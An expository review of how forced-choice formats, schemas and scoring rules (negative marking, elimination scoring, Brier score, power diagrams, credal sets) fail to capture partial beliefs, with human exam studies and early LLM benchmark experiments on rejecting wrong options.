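# Forced-choice answer formats and the beliefs they cannot express

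## Beliefs that a single answer cannot state

A forced-choice format requires the answerer to choose exactly one of the listed answers. School exams use it, and so do many of the benchmarks (standard test sets) that researchers use to compare large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Software developers also use it when they need a model to put one value into a data field or pass one setting to another program. Forced choice makes answers easy to count and for a program to read. But it can discard part of what the answerer believes, because a person or a model can know that some answers are wrong without knowing which one is right.

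Suppose a quiz asks which planet the moon Triton orbits, and offers A) Neptune, B) Uranus, C) Mars and D) Venus. One contestant remembers that Venus has no moons and that the moons of Mars have other names, but cannot choose between Neptune and Uranus. This contestant's probabilities for A to D are (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0), the pair belief. Another faintly remembers reading "Triton" near "Neptune" and has no view about the other planets, which gives (1/2, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6), the leaning belief. A third has never heard of Triton and has no information that favors any planet, which gives (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4).

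All three contestants can write A, which happens to be correct, so the quizmaster cannot tell from the answer which belief each one holds. The contestant with the leaning belief writes A as the best guess, the one with the pair belief may pick it at random from A and B, and the one with no information may pick it at random from all four options.

Each of the four options is either still possible or not, which makes 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Some option must be right, so the combination with nothing possible drops out, leaving 15 sets: four single options, six pairs, four triples and the full list. A letter can name only the four single options. With ten options, there are 1,023 sets and only ten letters. The leaning belief and no information both leave all four options open, so a contestant would have to give probabilities, not just name a set, to distinguish them.

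Exam designers have tried to let test takers express some of these beliefs. Otoyo and Bush, of London South Bank University, describe a system by Akeroyd in which a test taker starts with a single 100% bet on one option. Selecting two options splits it into two 50% bets, and selecting none splits it into four 25% bets. The pair belief and having no information each have their own reply in this system, but the leaning belief does not. Otoyo and Bush extended the system to let test takers select any subset of the options.

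Here, a model "believes" something if it has a stable disposition to answer and act as if that thing were true, or probable to some degree. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes a family of philosophical accounts of this kind, called dispositionalism. Whether the word "belief" fits language models at all is disputed. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, urges caution with it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out conditions that an internal representation would have to meet to count as a belief, and leave open the possibility that no representation in a model meets them.

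There is some behavioural evidence in favour. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave each model 16 differently framed requests about the same case, some asking for probabilities and some for decisions. For the most capable models, a single number inferred for each case predicted the replies not used to infer it, with a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95 (0.5 is chance). But each case had only two possible states, for example that a player in a game is or is not the werewolf. With two states, believing that one is false amounts to believing the other, so there must be at least three possible answers for anyone to reject one and still lack an answer.

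### Four states behind one letter

An exclusion, such as "not Venus", is a belief that some answer is wrong, held without knowing which answer is right. A disjunctive belief, such as "Neptune or Uranus", is a belief that one of several answers is right, without a settled view on which.

Absence of evidence is a different condition, in which the answerer has no information that bears on the question. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) includes test cases of this kind. In one, a model receives a social-media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of any reply, and must report how the crowd feels. Any definite answer would be invented, but models often give one.

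Equal probabilities are not enough to identify ignorance. A contestant who has never heard of Triton could reasonably assign 1/4 to each of four answers, and someone who has carefully inspected a fair four-sided die could assign the same probabilities to the next roll.

Someone may know everything relevant about two actions and still find them equally acceptable. This indifference between values concerns what is good, and no missing fact would settle it. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which compares the preferences models state with those their choices reveal, distinguishes it from indecision. In the paper's moral dilemmas, a model can answer "Equal" if the actions are equally valid or invalid, or "Depends" if it cannot decide.

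Exclusion and disjunctive belief are the hardest of the four to keep apart, because on the Triton question they come to the same thing. The list is complete and exactly one option is right, so the probabilities add up to 1 and

P(A or B) = 1 − P(C) − P(D).

If C and D have probability 0, then "A or B" has probability 1, provided the list of options is complete. Otherwise the truth might be something unlisted. The reverse inference, from certainty in "A or B" to ruling out C and D, requires that only one option can be right. On a question that says "select all that apply", a student may be sure of "A or B" and still think C is correct too.

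Open questions have no list of options, so ruling out one answer is different from knowing the right one. A historian may know that Swift did not write an anonymous pamphlet without knowing who did. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) tested something close to this. It took questions that a model had answered correctly and negated them, so that a good reply had to reject the original answer and name another of the same category, such as a different city. Models repeated the original answer in 37.4% to 71.1% of these cases, and did so more often when they had been more confident of it. They may have had difficulty with the word "not", so the result is weak evidence about whether models hold beliefs that only rule an answer out. It does show that a model may know an answer well and still fail to use that knowledge to reject it when the question is negated.

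One compromise for long or open lists is to ask for a few named candidates and group the rest under "other". *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs* (2026) adopted this format after trying to get a probability for every live candidate in a game. The model could not reliably list the candidates, and when the researchers supplied the list, its probabilities still depended too much on the presentation. The drawback is that "other" mixes candidates the model has ruled out with those it rates as unlikely.

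### What each format can carry

*Check The Scoreboard* (2026), which applies scoring schemes from education to language models, separates a test's response mode (what the answerer may reply) from its scoring rule (what each reply earns). The response mode determines which beliefs the answerer can express. The same multiple-choice question can ask for one letter, a list of the wrong options, or a probability for each option. Only the first is forced choice, and a single letter cannot express any of the four states.

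Yes/no questions express exclusions better. The contestant can answer "no" to "Is it Venus?", and four such questions would reveal both zeros in the pair belief. But they would also force a yes or a no on Neptune, where the contestant has neither answer. Some researchers therefore add a third reply. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compares prompts with and without "Unanswerable". *BeliefScope* (2026) offers false, uncertain and true, and separately asks for a probability from 0 to 100. It asks both questions about a proposition and about its negation. If the verdicts are coded as 0, 1 and 2, a coherent pair should sum to 2.

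Even the numerical answer leaves out part of a belief if it concerns only one option. The contestants with the pair belief and the leaning belief both say 50 when asked how probable it is that Triton orbits Neptune.

On a rating scale, such as 1 to 5, respondents can choose the middle to express indifference, lack of evidence or a considered judgement that the thing is average. A single rating can misrepresent a disjunctive belief even more badly. A critic who is sure that a film is either a 1 or a 5, and who averages the two, reports a 3, a rating the critic has ruled out.

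Software also imposes answer formats. A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields an output must contain and the values each may take. An enum is a field that accepts only values from a fixed list, such as "positive", "negative" and "mixed". Under OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a feature for making replies fit a schema, developers must mark every field as required, and the model returns a value for each. To allow for missing information, a developer has to let the field accept null, an empty value. There is a separate refusal field, but it is for refusals on safety grounds. The documentation warns that the model may hallucinate values if the input is unrelated to the schema.

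Schemas can allow richer answers, for example through a field that accepts a list of options. An enum covering every non-empty subset of ten options would need 1,023 values, slightly more than the 1,000 that OpenAI permits. *General Decision Models* (2026) goes further and has models give a probability for every option, including the zeros. That schema can fully express the pair belief, but it also contains a "choice" field for a single option, and a program that reads only that field still receives just one letter.

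In a tool call, a model names a function and supplies its arguments, and other software runs it. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a weather function with a required location and an optional unit, which must be celsius or fahrenheit. Leaving out the unit could mean that the user did not specify one or that either will do, and the weather program cannot distinguish these cases. A date argument for a flight search takes one date, so "1 or 2 June" requires two searches or a question to the user.

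Constrained decoding enforces the formats set by schemas and tool calls. A model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, and the software blocks every token that would break the schema. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* promises "guaranteed field types and required fields" by this method. The method adds no new place to express a partial belief. An unconstrained model can ignore the format and write in prose that it has no evidence, but, as Usman points out, constrained decoding makes such a refusal impossible. The model can then hedge only where the schema has room for it, for instance in a free-text field.

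| Format | Exclusion | Disjunctive belief | Absence of evidence | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, one letter | No | No | Only with an escape option | Only with an "equal" option |
| Yes/no | Yes, one answer at a time | Only if the question names the alternatives | Only with a third reply | Only with a third reply |
| Rating scale | No | No | Midpoint, ambiguous | Midpoint, ambiguous |
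| Required enum field | No | No | Only with null or a listed escape value | Only with a listed value |
| Tool call | No | Only through several calls | By omitting an optional argument, ambiguous | By omitting an optional argument, ambiguous |
| Constrained decoding | As the schema allows | As the schema allows | As the schema allows | As the schema allows |

An escape option is a listed answer that commits to nothing, such as "insufficient evidence", null or "I don't know". "None of the above" is different because it claims that every other listed answer is wrong, and that claim can be false. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) used "none of the above" as the correct answer to some questions and as a wrong option in others. On the Triton question, it is wrong. "I don't know" is a fair reply from the contestant with the pair belief, but it leaves out what the contestant knows about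 Mars and Venus.

The difference between "none of the above" and "I don't know" also shows up in results. *SATA-BENCH* (2025), a benchmark of select-all-that-apply questions, tried each phrase as the stopping signal in a procedure for selecting several options. Three small models found the exact set of right answers 1.1 to 2.2 percentage points more often with "none of the above", and they tended to select too many options with "I don't know". The paper's explanation is that models are more likely to pick a wrong answer than to say "I don't know". A simpler explanation may be that once a model has selected the options it thinks are right and believes the rest are wrong, only "none of the above" states what it believes.

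### Calibration and the Brier score

Many researchers ask for a confidence figure alongside the answer, and two measures of such figures recur throughout the literature. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that turn out right. Henning, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack*, give the usual condition, which looks only at the model's top answer:

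P(Y = Ŷ | p̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

Y is the correct answer, Ŷ the model's top answer and p̂ the probability it assigns to that answer. Of all answers with 70% confidence, 70% should be right. To measure the departure from this, researchers sort n answers into M bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|.

|Bₘ| is the number of answers in bin m, acc(Bₘ) the share of them that are right and conf(Bₘ) their average confidence. If half of a model's answers have an average confidence of 0.9 and 80% of them are right, while the other half have 0.6 and 60% are right, the error is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

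A contestant who guesses among four options, says "25%" each time and is right a quarter of the time has a calibration error of zero, so a low error does not show knowledge. The measure also ignores how probability is divided among the options below the top answer, a limit that *RCProb* (2026) states explicitly. The pair belief and the leaning belief are therefore both recorded as "A, 50%" and fall in the same bin. Henning and colleagues also define a stricter class-wise calibration, which applies the condition to every option separately. It requires that an option with probability 0 never be right, so false exclusions count as errors.

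The Brier score is the squared distance between the stated probabilities and what turned out true, and lower is better. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised it for weather forecasts:

P = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ (fᵢⱼ − Eᵢⱼ)².

Here fᵢⱼ is the probability of outcome j in forecast i, and Eᵢⱼ is 1 if that outcome occurred and 0 otherwise. The score ranges from 0 to 2. Brier required the outcomes to be mutually exclusive and exhaustive, the same two assumptions that made "not C and not D" equivalent to "A or B".

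Some papers on language models use the name for something narrower. In *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) it is the mean squared difference between the confidence cᵢ in the given answer and its correctness zᵢ, which is 1 or 0:

BS = (1/n) Σᵢ (cᵢ − zᵢ)².

*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) keeps the sum over all classes from Brier's original score, which affects how partial beliefs are scored. When both contestants answer A with confidence 1/2, the narrow version gives the pair belief and the leaning belief the same score whichever answer is correct. Brier's original scores them differently because it uses all four probabilities.

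## What scoring rules reward, in theory and in human exams

A scoring rule influences the answers people give as well as grading them. Someone who wants the most marks can calculate the expected score of each permitted reply and give the one with the highest. The expected score is the sum of the reply's scores under each possible truth, weighted by the probability of that truth. For contestants in the Triton quiz, this calculation is simple arithmetic, and it shows which of their beliefs a quizmaster could recover from their replies. The point values below come from *Check The Scoreboard*.

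### The best reply under each rule

Number-right scoring gives one point for the correct answer and nothing otherwise. The expected score for choosing an option equals the probability that it is correct, so the best choice is always the most likely option. The three contestants therefore answer as they did before, with an expected score of 0.5 for the pair belief and the leaning belief and 0.25 for no information. A blank scores zero, so even a contestant with no information has a higher expected score from guessing.

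Examiners use negative marking to discourage such guesses. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 1/3 and abstaining scores 0. An answer with probability p then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p)/3 = (4p − 1)/3,

which is positive when p is above 1/4. But the largest of four probabilities that add up to 1 is never below 1/4, so abstaining never beats the best guess. It can only tie with it, and does so for the contestant with no information. The other two contestants answer as before and expect 1/3 each. A harsher penalty would persuade more people to abstain, but these two would start abstaining at the same point, because both give their best option a probability of 1/2. Like "I don't know", an abstention would also hide any exclusions.

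Under elimination scoring, contestants identify the wrong options instead. In one version, the score is the share of the three wrong options that the contestant removes, or zero if the contestant removes the right one. Removing k options with a total probability of q has an expected score of (k/3)(1 − q). For the contestant with the pair belief, removing C and D gives a certain 2/3, while also removing B gives an even chance of a full point or nothing. The contestant with the leaning belief does best to remove B, C and D, which has an expected score of 0.5, against 0.44 for removing two of them. For the contestant with no information, removing one, two or three options has an expected score of 0.25, 0.33 or 0.25, so removing two at random is best. A quizmaster who sees C and D removed therefore cannot tell whether the contestant knows they are wrong or has no information.

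A penalty fixes this. In the version with negative marks, each wrong option removed earns 1/3, and removing the right one costs a full point. Removing an option with probability p changes the expected score by

(1 − p)/3 − p = (1 − 4p)/3,

so it pays to remove an option only if its probability is below 1/4. The contestant with the pair belief removes C and D and expects 2/3. The one with the leaning belief removes B, C and D and expects 1/3. The contestant with no information neither gains nor loses on average by removing anything, and can leave the list alone. A slightly larger penalty breaks that tie: if removing the right option costs 4/3, the threshold falls to 1/5, and leaving the list alone becomes strictly the best reply for this contestant. The other two reply as before.

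Negative marking is a special case of this rule. Removing three options earns 1 or −1/3, the same as choosing the fourth, and removing none is the same as abstaining. Removing one or two options can express an exclusion or a disjunctive belief, but only roughly. Removing an option means that the contestant gives it a probability below 1/4, which is much weaker than having ruled it out. The contestant with the leaning belief gives B, C and D a probability of 1/6 each and removes all three, as would a contestant who is certain of Neptune.

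It would be better to learn exactly which options someone has ruled out. *Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing* (2015) aims to do this by having paid data labelers select every option that could be correct. No scoring rule with finite marks can fully achieve this. Suppose a contestant gives Mars a tiny probability ε and so should list Neptune, Uranus and Mars. Expected scores change continuously with the probabilities, so if the marks make that list the best one for every positive ε, it must still be at least as good as "Neptune, Uranus" when ε is 0 and Mars is ruled out. Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, prove a general version of this argument.

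An infinite penalty would avoid the problem. The logarithmic scoring rule has one, because a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to the truth, which is minus infinity if that probability was zero. Examiners cannot deduct infinitely many points, but they can set a low threshold. If contestants are to remove only options they consider less than 5% likely, and each wrong option removed earns 1/3 of a point, then removing the right one must deduct 19/3 points, or about 6.3.

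Under confidence-based marking, the contestant gives one letter and a confidence level. Low confidence scores 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, medium scores 2 or −2, and high scores 3 or −6. If p is the contestant's probability of being right, the expected scores are p, 4p − 2 and 9p − 6, so low confidence is the best choice below p = 2/3, medium between 2/3 and 4/5, and high above 4/5. All three Triton contestants are below 2/3, so they all report low confidence, and the quizmaster is no better off than with a letter alone.

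Answer-until-correct scoring lets the contestant try again after each mistake. The right answer earns 1 point on the first try, 2/3 on the second, 1/3 on the third and 0 on the fourth. The best strategy is to try the options from most to least likely, which gives an expected score of 0.83 for the contestant with the pair belief, 0.67 for the one with the leaning belief and 0.5 for the one with no information. Knowing that C and D are wrong raises the expected score even though the contestant never says so, because the right answer always comes within two tries. The quizmaster sees this knowledge only if the first try fails, so it stays hidden when a contestant starts with A on the Triton question and finishes at once.

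A contestant can also give all four probabilities, which the quizmaster marks with the Brier score. If the contestant believes p and reports f, the expected loss is

Σᵢ (fᵢ − pᵢ)² + 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ².

The terms after the first sum depend only on the belief. The first sum is zero if the report matches the belief and positive otherwise, so only an honest report gets the best expected score. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), such rules became a principled way to assess forecasts in the 1970s, with applications in meteorology, economics and psychology.

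An honest contestant with the pair belief expects a loss of 0.5. Reporting the leaning belief's numbers would raise the expected loss to 0.67, and claiming certainty in A would raise it to 1. The rule also penalizes false exclusions. If Triton had turned out to orbit Mars, the contestant with the pair belief would have lost 1.5, twice as much as the one who reported 1/4 for every option.

| Rule | Pair belief | Leaning belief | No information |
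|---|---|---|---|
| Number-right | A or B (0.50) | A (0.50) | Any letter (0.25) |
| Negative marking | A or B (0.33) | A (0.33) | Any letter, or abstain (0) |
| Elimination by share | Remove C, D (0.67) | Remove B, C, D (0.50) | Remove any two (0.33) |
| Elimination with penalty | Remove C, D (0.67) | Remove B, C, D (0.33) | Remove nothing, or anything (0) |
| Confidence-based marking | A or B, low (0.50) | A, low (0.50) | Any letter, low (0.25) |
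| Answer until correct | A and B first (0.83) | A first (0.67) | Any order (0.50) |
| Brier score | All four probabilities (loss 0.50) | All four probabilities (loss 0.67) | All four probabilities (loss 0.75) |

Expected scores are in brackets.

### Which menus of answers can work

*Eliciting truthful answers to multiple-choice questions* (Lambert and Shoham, 2009) studies the general problem, in which a respondent must select exactly one answer from a list and receives a payment that depends on the answer and on what turns out to be true. The questioner has decided which answer each possible belief should lead to. Payments that make this answer the best one for every respondent exist if and only if the regions of belief assigned to the answers form a pattern called a power diagram.

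To picture this, drop Venus from the quiz. A belief about the three remaining planets is then a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty in one planet, the midpoint of each side for an even split between two, and the centre for equal probabilities. The questioner divides this triangle into regions, one for each permitted reply. (With four options the triangle becomes a tetrahedron, which is harder to draw but works the same way.)

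Each reply can be pictured as a sheet above the triangle, whose height at any point is the reply's expected score for someone with that belief. The sheet is flat, though it may tilt, because the expected score halfway between two beliefs is the average of the expected scores at those beliefs. A contestant chooses the reply whose sheet is highest at their own point. Seen from above, the regions where different sheets are highest meet along straight lines and form a power diagram.

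The textbook definition looks different. It gives each reply j a point sⱼ, called its site, and a weight wⱼ. The region for reply j contains every belief x for which ‖x − sⱼ‖² − wⱼ is smaller than for any other reply, or ties for smallest. If the weights are equal, each belief simply belongs to its nearest site, and raising a weight enlarges that reply's region. To get from sites to sheets, multiply out the square:

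‖x − sⱼ‖² − wⱼ = ‖x‖² − 2sⱼ·x + ‖sⱼ‖² − wⱼ.

The term ‖x‖² is the same for every reply, so it does not affect the comparison. The remaining terms are linear in x, so flat sheets of height 2sⱼ·x + wⱼ − ‖sⱼ‖² give the same regions. Frongillo and Kash prove the theorem this way, and the same steps in reverse convert any set of payments into sites and weights. For number-right scoring, *Power Diagram Detection with Applications to Information Elicitation* (Borgwardt and Frongillo, 2017) places the sites at the corners of the triangle with equal weights, which divides the triangle into three equal regions that meet at the centre.

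One natural question that fails this test is "Have you ruled anything out?" In the full quiz, a contestant who believes (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0) should say yes, and so should one who believes (0, 0, 1/2, 1/2). A contestant who holds the average of these beliefs, (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4), has ruled nothing out and should say no. But if "yes" has the higher expected score for the first two contestants, it also has the higher expected score for the third, so no choice of marks can get all three to tell the truth. The quizmaster has to ask which options contestants have ruled out, as elimination scoring does.

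Asking people how close they are to knowing nothing runs into the same difficulty. *Multi-Observation Elicitation* (2017) considers asking whether someone's probabilities are "close" to uniform, "intermediate" or "far" from it, and shows that payments can elicit a truthful reply if they depend on two independent outcomes drawn from the same distribution. Daily weather might provide something like that, but a quiz question has only one answer, so it cannot provide a second independent outcome.

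The regions in a power diagram are always convex, so any mixture of two beliefs in a region also lies in it. The question about ruling things out violates this requirement. But convexity is not enough, as Lambert points out in an abstract for Caltech's *Bray Theory Workshop*. Suppose the three-planet quiz came with these instructions: "Write Neptune if you think it is more likely than not. Otherwise, write whichever of Uranus and Mars you think is likelier." The first instruction divides the triangle along the straight line where Neptune has probability 1/2. The second divides the part below that line with another line that ends where the two meet, like the stem of a T. All three regions are convex, but they do not form a power diagram.

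Even so, no way of assigning marks makes these instructions worth following. For them to be worth following, contestants on the cut who think Uranus likelier than Mars would have to expect the same marks from writing Neptune as from writing Uranus, so the sheets for those two answers must have the same height along that half of the cut. Because the sheets are flat, they must then agree along the whole cut. The same argument on the other half shows that the sheets for Neptune and Mars also agree along the whole cut. Someone who gives Neptune 1/2, Uranus 2/5 and Mars 1/10 would therefore expect as many marks from writing Mars as from writing Uranus. Below the cut, the sheets for Uranus and Mars either coincide or one is higher everywhere, so contestants there have no reason to choose between the two planets according to which they think is likelier.

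The remedy is to ask everyone two separately marked questions: whether Neptune is more likely than not, and which of Uranus and Mars is likelier. The stem of the T then extends through the cut, making four regions. For defects that are harder to spot, Borgwardt and Frongillo give a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, that checks whether a proposed set of regions is a power diagram.

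The theorem allows a reply that expresses a partial belief, such as "Neptune or Uranus", to have its own region. Under elimination scoring with a penalty, it does, and the region's borders lie where an option's probability is 1/4. But if examinees can only reply with one of four letters, there are at most four regions, whatever marks the examiner sets.

### When a belief is a set of probabilities

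So far every contestant has had exact probabilities, which cannot distinguish someone who has never heard of Triton from someone predicting the roll of a fair four-sided die. Some statisticians and philosophers therefore represent a belief as a set of probability distributions, called a credal set. The person with the die has a set with one member, (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4). The set for the person who knows nothing about Triton contains every distribution over the four planets. "Neptune or Uranus, and I have no view on which" becomes the set of all distributions (p, 1 − p, 0, 0), which arguably represents a disjunctive belief better than an even split does.

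Scoring such beliefs is difficult because a report has a separate expected score under each distribution in the set, and the best report may differ from one distribution to another. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, require an honest report to do at least as well as any other under every distribution in the forecaster's set, and strictly better under at least one. They prove that no scoring rule meets this requirement. Without the "strictly better" condition, the only rules that qualify give every report the same score.

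The quiz shows why. If a contestant's set contains every distribution, reporting complete ignorance must do at least as well as any other report under each of them, including (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0). A second contestant who holds exactly (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0) can therefore do no better than to report complete ignorance, and has no reason to share what he or she knows.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011) showed in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* that no real-valued score is strictly proper for forecasts that state a lower and an upper probability. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of this result to argue that two views held by the philosopher Jim Joyce are incompatible. The first is that degrees of belief are rational because of their closeness to the truth, and the second is that sets of probability functions model belief better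 than exact numbers do.

Singh and colleagues avoid their own impossibility result by involving the person who will use the forecast. This decision-maker has to turn the reported set of distributions into one course of action, for example by averaging them in some proportion. A forecaster who knew the exact proportion could report only the resulting average and hide the rest of the set. The decision-maker therefore announces only how likely each proportion is, draws one at random after receiving the report, acts on it and pays the forecaster a share of the proceeds. Because any proportion might be drawn, the forecaster can lose by misstating any part of the set. This makes honesty strictly best for forecasters who judge their own prospects by the same random mixtures, though one who prepares for the worst case would reason differently.

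Another approach is to keep the ordinary Brier score and ask which forecasts a person would consider acceptable. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, show that the answer depends on how people choose when their probabilities disagree. Take someone who thinks the chance of rain is either 0.3 or 0.8. If a forecast is acceptable whenever it is best under at least one of these probabilities, the acceptable forecasts are 0.3 and 0.8, the original set. If it is acceptable whenever no other forecast is better under both, every forecast from 0.3 to 0.8 is acceptable. Someone who wants the best worst case will forecast 0.5, which is neither of the probabilities they consider possible.

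That last result raises the problem with the die again. Under the Brier score, a cautious person who knows nothing about an event forecasts 0.5, and so does someone who knows that the event is a fair coin toss. The other two decision rules distinguish these people, but only if the examiner learns every forecast each of them finds acceptable, and a single submitted forecast reveals just one.

### What happened in human exams

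Psychologists tried several of these rules on students long before anyone had proved the general theorems. Coombs, Milholland and Womer (1956) introduced both versions of elimination scoring described above in *The Assessment of Partial Knowledge*. *Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing* quotes their conclusion that there was "clear evidence for the existence of partial information" behind answers to multiple-choice questions. Elimination scoring would be pointless if students either knew an answer or knew nothing.

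Gibbons, Olkin and Sobel (1979), in *A Subset Selection Technique for Scoring Items on a Multiple Choice Test*, let test takers choose any subset of the options that they believed contained the correct answer. The score depends on the size of the subset and whether it includes the correct answer. They worked out the mean and variance of the score per question and used these to calculate how many questions a test needs for the average score to be a good measure of what someone knows.

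The variance matters because lucky guesses reduce a test's reliability, the extent to which it would give the same people similar results if they took an equivalent version. Suppose two students have the pair belief on all 40 questions of an exam. Under number-right scoring, each expects 20 marks, but luck alone gives their totals a standard deviation of about 3.2 marks. Under elimination scoring, they can remove two wrong options every time, and both get 26.7 marks. The advantage shrinks if students only lean towards an answer, because the best reply is then a gamble under both rules.

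Bradbard and Green (1986), in *Use of the Coombs Elimination Procedure in Classroom Tests*, tested elimination scoring with 29 college students in a statistics course. The students took five multiple-choice tests in which they marked the incorrect options, and they knew how the scoring worked. Guessing declined, and it declined further between the first and final exams. Reliability was modestly higher than for a standard test. Less guessing may explain this, but reliability did not improve further as guessing continued to decline, which is some evidence against that explanation. Bradbard and Green simulated the standard scores instead of giving a standard test, so the study cannot show how the same students would have behaved if they had had to pick one letter.

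Other researchers wanted the probabilities themselves. *Check The Scoreboard* cites de Finetti (1965), the Italian probability theorist, for the idea of rewarding test takers for calibrated certainty. De Finetti had a good reason to prefer scores to bets, which Schervish and colleagues explain with an example. A bookmaker must name a price for a bet, and a gambler who already knows the outcome will always take the winning side. A bookmaker who realises this does best to name a price of 0 if the event seems less likely than not, and 1 if it seems more likely. An examiner also knows the answers, so students who had to offer the examiner bets would in effect answer yes or no. A Brier score involves no opponent, so it removes this reason to exaggerate.

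Massengill and Shuford (1966), in *Direct vs Indirect Assessment of Simple Knowledge Structures*, used a mathematical model to compare what an instructor can learn from students' choices and from their probabilities. In the model, written for the United States Air Force, a student answering a question with two options has learned the fact, learned its opposite or learned nothing, and so gives the correct option a probability of 1, 0 or 1/2. The instructor can identify the student's state from one probability but not from one choice, because students who have learned nothing pick at random and look as if they had learned either the fact or its opposite. If the three states are equally common, an instructor who sees one choice from each student can classify only two thirds of them correctly.

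In theory, the instructor can make up for this by asking the same question repeatedly. A student who has learned nothing has only a 1 in 16 chance of giving the same answer five times in a row if each guess is independent, but real students would remember their first answer. Massengill and Shuford acknowledge that stating probabilities may take students longer per question, but expect that the instructor could save time by not repeating questions. They tested no students, so their result shows how much information a choice discards under ideal conditions but doesn't establish that students can state their probabilities accurately.

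*A comparative study of measures of partial knowledge in multiple-choice tests* (Ben-Simon, Budescu and Nevo, 1997) made the broadest comparison. It applied seven testing methods to multiple-choice tests in four subject areas, with different people using different methods, and judged the results by six criteria. Examinees made surprisingly heavy use of the extra ways to answer. No method was uniformly better than the rest, and how well each worked depended on the content of the test. More able examinees were also better judges of what they knew, and could gain more from these methods. A higher score may therefore reflect good self-assessment as well as subject knowledge. Whether that is a flaw depends on the purpose of the exam. It might be welcome in a test for doctors, who have to know when to ask a colleague, but less welcome in a spelling test.

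Later work has tried to improve how replies are analyzed. Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling partial knowledge on multiple-choice items using elimination testing*, used item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate a person's ability from their pattern of answers across questions. Standard versions often record only whether each answer was right, but theirs gives partial credit based on which options a student eliminated, so it can estimate ability more accurately. They illustrated it with an exam in an undergraduate engineering course, which shows that the method is usable in a real class but is little evidence of how large the gain would be elsewhere.

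All the calculations above assume that students are trying to maximise their expected score, but some may not be. Consider a student with the pair belief who needs one more full point on the last question to pass. Under elimination with a penalty, the honest reply earns 2/3 of a point for certain, so the student fails. Striking out Uranus as well gives an even chance of passing. Strictly proper rules have the same weakness, because they guarantee that honesty is optimal only for someone who wants to maximise their expected score.

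Most multiple-choice exams still use number-right scoring. *Check The Scoreboard* attributes this to the method's simplicity, and reports that test anxiety has limited the adoption of alternatives. The human studies make number-right scoring look fairly reasonable, since the alternatives improved classroom reliability only modestly, none was best across subjects, and all of them require students to learn a scoring system as well as the course material. Language models do not get nervous in exams, so anxiety, at least, is not a reason to avoid the alternatives when testing them.

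## Benchmark experiments that let models reject or eliminate options

One way to test whether someone can reject wrong answers is to remove the right one. Suppose the quizmaster replaces Neptune with "none of the above" in the Triton question, leaving Uranus, Mars and Venus as the other options. The contestant with the leaning belief gave Neptune a probability of 1/2 and each other planet 1/6, so "none of the above" now has a probability of 1/2 and is the best reply. The contestant with the pair belief still has two equally good replies, and the one with no information still has to guess. In theory, the change should not make any contestant less likely to be right.

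In practice it might. Some people recognise the name Neptune when they see it but cannot recall it unprompted. And because quizzes almost always list the right answer, a contestant may reasonably conclude that Triton must orbit one of the three planets shown. Both reasons could apply to language models. Researchers have therefore also asked models to judge answers one at a time, or to name the wrong ones. This helps show whether a model has no belief that an option is wrong, or has that belief but fails to use it.

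### Early experiments

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic's own models, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training). Large models were well calibrated when choosing among lettered options. But a model can manage that by comparing the options, and the researchers wanted to know whether it could judge each one on its own. They replaced the last option of each question in MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, with "none of the above", whether or not the original option was correct. Accuracy fell sharply. Calibration for the last option also became much worse, because even the largest model chose "none of the above" too rarely. Putting 20 solved examples in the prompt did not help.

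The same models did much better when the researchers showed them one proposed answer and asked whether it was true or false. The largest model was well calibrated on these questions, except at the extremes, where it was overconfident. It apparently had some information about which answers were wrong but did not use it when "none of the above" was on the list. But the "none of the above" test is also harder, because a model must reject every other option, including the most tempting, while the true/false test used one wrong answer per question, chosen at random.

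In *It's Not Easy Being Wrong*, Balepur, Palta and Rudinger (2023) cut multiple-choice questions down to two options and asked models to pick either the right one or the wrong one. Both tasks need the same knowledge, because knowing which of two options is right also means knowing which is wrong. They tested seven models from the GPT-3.5, LLaMA-2 and Falcon families on 500 questions from each of four datasets on common sense and science. On every dataset, every model was less accurate at picking the wrong option than the right one. Smaller models often scored below chance when asked for the wrong option, even with ten examples in the prompt, presumably because they kept naming the right answer. The gap was narrower for larger models.

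Random variation cannot explain this, because GPT-3.5 gave the same direct answer 98.2% of the time when asked one set of science questions twice, but its choice of the wrong option was consistent with its direct answer only 72.3% of the time. When Balepur and colleagues read a sample of failed explanations, many argued that the option was correct when the task was to show that it was incorrect. They also had LLaMA-2 eliminate options from longer lists one at a time before answering, and its accuracy fell with each round. These models had trouble using the information behind their direct answers to identify wrong options.

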